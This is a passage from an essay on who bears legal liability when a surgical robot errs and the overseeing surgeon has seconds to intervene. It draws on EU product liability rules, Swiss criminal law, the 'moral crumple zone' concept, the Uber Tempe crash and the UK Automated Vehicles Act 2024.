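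The most useful provision for the two-second case is that a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If the robot was defective and the surgeon was also slow to press the stop button, the patient can claim the full amount from the manufacturer, which can then try to recover some of it from the surgeon or hospital. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims involving AI, so national law still governs claims against surgeons and hospitals.

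Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose settling more of this in advance with "Robo-Terms", modelled on the standard terms that divide responsibility between buyers and sellers in international trade. For example, a hospital and a manufacturer could agree who is responsible for the robot between an alarm and the surgeon's response. That could prevent long disputes between their insurers, but the agreement would not bind a prosecutor or a patient who had not signed it.

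### Criminal liability and the principle of trust

In much of continental Europe, a surgeon's mistake can also be a crime. *Who is Liable for the Mistake in Treatment* (Vuletić and Koprivčić, 2023) reports that Germany and Austria prosecute serious medical errors as bodily injury or negligent homicide, while Croatia and Slovenia have a specific offence of negligent treatment. The United States deals with such errors mainly through civil claims.

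Swiss law gives the clearest answer to the two-second case. De Snaijer's *Trusting Robots* distinguishes between robots that copy the surgeon's hands and robots that perform some tasks independently. The first kind is legally an extension of the surgeon's hands, and the surgeon is responsible for it, as for a scalpel. With the second kind, the surgeon must watch the robot and be ready to intervene, but is not criminally negligent if a careful surgeon in the same position could not have regained control in time.

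This defence does not help a surgeon who should not have taken on the task. Swiss law treats it as negligent to accept work that one cannot perform properly, and a surgeon using a robot must be able to finish the operation without it. De Snaijer cites one surgeon's estimate that it takes at least 15 operations at the console to learn the da Vinci and 50 more to use it correctly. No medical organisation's guideline required that many.

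| Change to the two-second case | Who becomes more exposed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The robot sounded a clear alarm at the start | Surgeon | A careful surgeon would have responded |
| The alarm had sounded falsely 20 times that morning | Manufacturer, and the hospital if staff had reported it | The design taught the surgeon to ignore the alarm |
| The surgeon had never trained on the robot | Surgeon and hospital | Neither should have let the operation begin |
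| The surgeon pressed stop in time, but the arm kept moving | Manufacturer, or whoever maintained the robot | The stop function failed |
| The tool was cutting exactly where the surgeon had planned | Surgeon | The error was in the approved plan |

When surgeons work with other people, a principle of trust limits what each person must check. A surgeon may assume that the anaesthetist is doing the job properly unless there are concrete signs of a problem. Swiss courts have applied this principle only to humans, so a surgeon cannot yet rely on it when working with a robot. De Snaijer argues that this restriction is too strict, because a robot built to be faster and more precise than surgeons would lose much of its purpose if they had to check its every small movement.

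De Snaijer therefore proposes extending the principle to robots that a competent authority has certified as safe. Until then, and for robots still in trials, surgeons should work on a principle of mistrust. In the two-second case, a surgeon with a certified robot would have to react to visible signs of trouble but would not have to check each cut beforehand.

The weak point of this proposal is the certificate. A CE mark covers a device used for its intended purpose, and the trials behind it are usually too small to reveal rare failures, so it indicates little about how the robot will behave in an untested emergency. A surgeon would have better grounds for trusting the robot based on its record in a particular kind of operation, but would find it harder to know in advance when the law allowed that trust.

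Under current law, a surgeon who thinks a robot's alert is wrong may override it, but needs a valid reason and should document that reason. De Snaijer expects that once a robot performs reliably enough, ignoring its directions is likely to count as negligent. Surgeons would still have formal authority to overrule the robot but might be afraid to use it, so final authority could shift towards the robot in practice without a decision by legislators.

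### The overseer who absorbs the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone", which Ito used for the driver who takes the blame for an automated car. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France 447, after which the public focused more on the pilots than on the automation that had left them in control of a confusing aircraft.

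In March 2018, a test car driven by Uber's software hit and killed a woman who was crossing a road with a bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and that software delayed hard braking by a second to avoid false alarms. The company was relying on the safety driver, who was looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

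The driver was partly to blame, since the NTSB thought an attentive person could probably have avoided the collision. But Uber had left the driver alone with a long, monotonous monitoring task, which people do badly according to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited. Criminal law dealt with the driver's inattention and left the company decisions that made it likely to other kinds of law.

Jones (2015), in *The Ironies of Automation Law*, argues that lawmakers often respond to automation by simply adding a human to the loop or removing one, and that this backfires. Jones examines five cases, including railway safety, automated calls and Europe's rules on automated decisions, and finds that in each the law focused on what the machine could do and neglected how people and machines depend on each other, which left the value it was meant to protect less secure. Jones wants designers to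 compare different ways of dividing work between human and machine, and to list what they can and cannot predict about the system, before anyone relies on it.

One of Jones's opening examples is weaker than the argument it supports. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Jones attributes this to a crew unwilling to challenge its radar system, but the US Navy's investigation found that the system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing and that crew members under stress had reported it as descending. People can misread a machine that works, so the case is a reason to be cautious about human override too.

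Article 14 partly addresses Jones's criticism because, besides requiring a human overseer, it lists what the system must enable that person to do and mentions the danger of relying too much on a machine. The AI Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital could formally satisfy these duties and still give a surgeon a stop button that is impossible to press in time. The word "effectively" in Article 14 gives a court some basis for rejecting that arrangement, but no court has yet ruled on this for a surgical robot.

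The main reply to Elish and Jones is that making a named person responsible keeps that person careful and gives the victim someone to hold to account. Vuletić and Koprivčić, a criminal lawyer and a surgeon, report the argument that the possibility of prosecution makes doctors more cautious, and the objection that fear of prosecution leads to defensive medicine, in which doctors order needless tests to protect themselves. They conclude that the final decision in surgery should always stay with a human.

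Vuletić and Koprivčić support this with a case from the war in Croatia in 1991 and 1992. Surgeons treating a gunshot wound tied off a carotid artery instead of reconstructing it as the textbooks advised. This risked a stroke, but it freed them to operate on other badly injured people, and the patient survived. Vuletić and Koprivčić are sure that a machine would have followed the guidelines. That may be true of a robot with fixed rules, but not necessarily of one with a learned policy. One good outcome also cannot show that the surgeons' choice was the best one. The example is more convincing as an argument about responsibility. Somebody had to put one patient at risk for the sake of others, and a patient's family can reasonably want a person to make that decision and be able to explain it.

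The threat of punishment improves care only where the person can change the outcome. Punishing a surgeon who had one second to react will not make the next surgeon faster. It might make surgeons refuse to use robots that leave them so little time, which would put pressure on manufacturers, but holding manufacturers liable would do that more directly. Patients can also be compensated without blaming the surgeon. Under the EU's product liability rules, they can claim compensation for injuries caused by a defective robot without proving fault, and New Zealand and the Nordic countries compensate many treatment injuries whether or not anyone was negligent.

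Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised car is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives while it is driving itself. A company authorised by the government is responsible for the driving instead. The person keeps other duties, such as insuring the car. If the car asks the person to take over, the immunity lasts until the end of a set transition period, which gives them time to do so.

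A similar rule for surgery would make the manufacturer responsible for the first seconds after a robot's error and the surgeon responsible for what followed. This transition period would have to differ between a robot that signals for help and one that does not detect its error, because in the second case the surgeon gets no warning that the period has begun.
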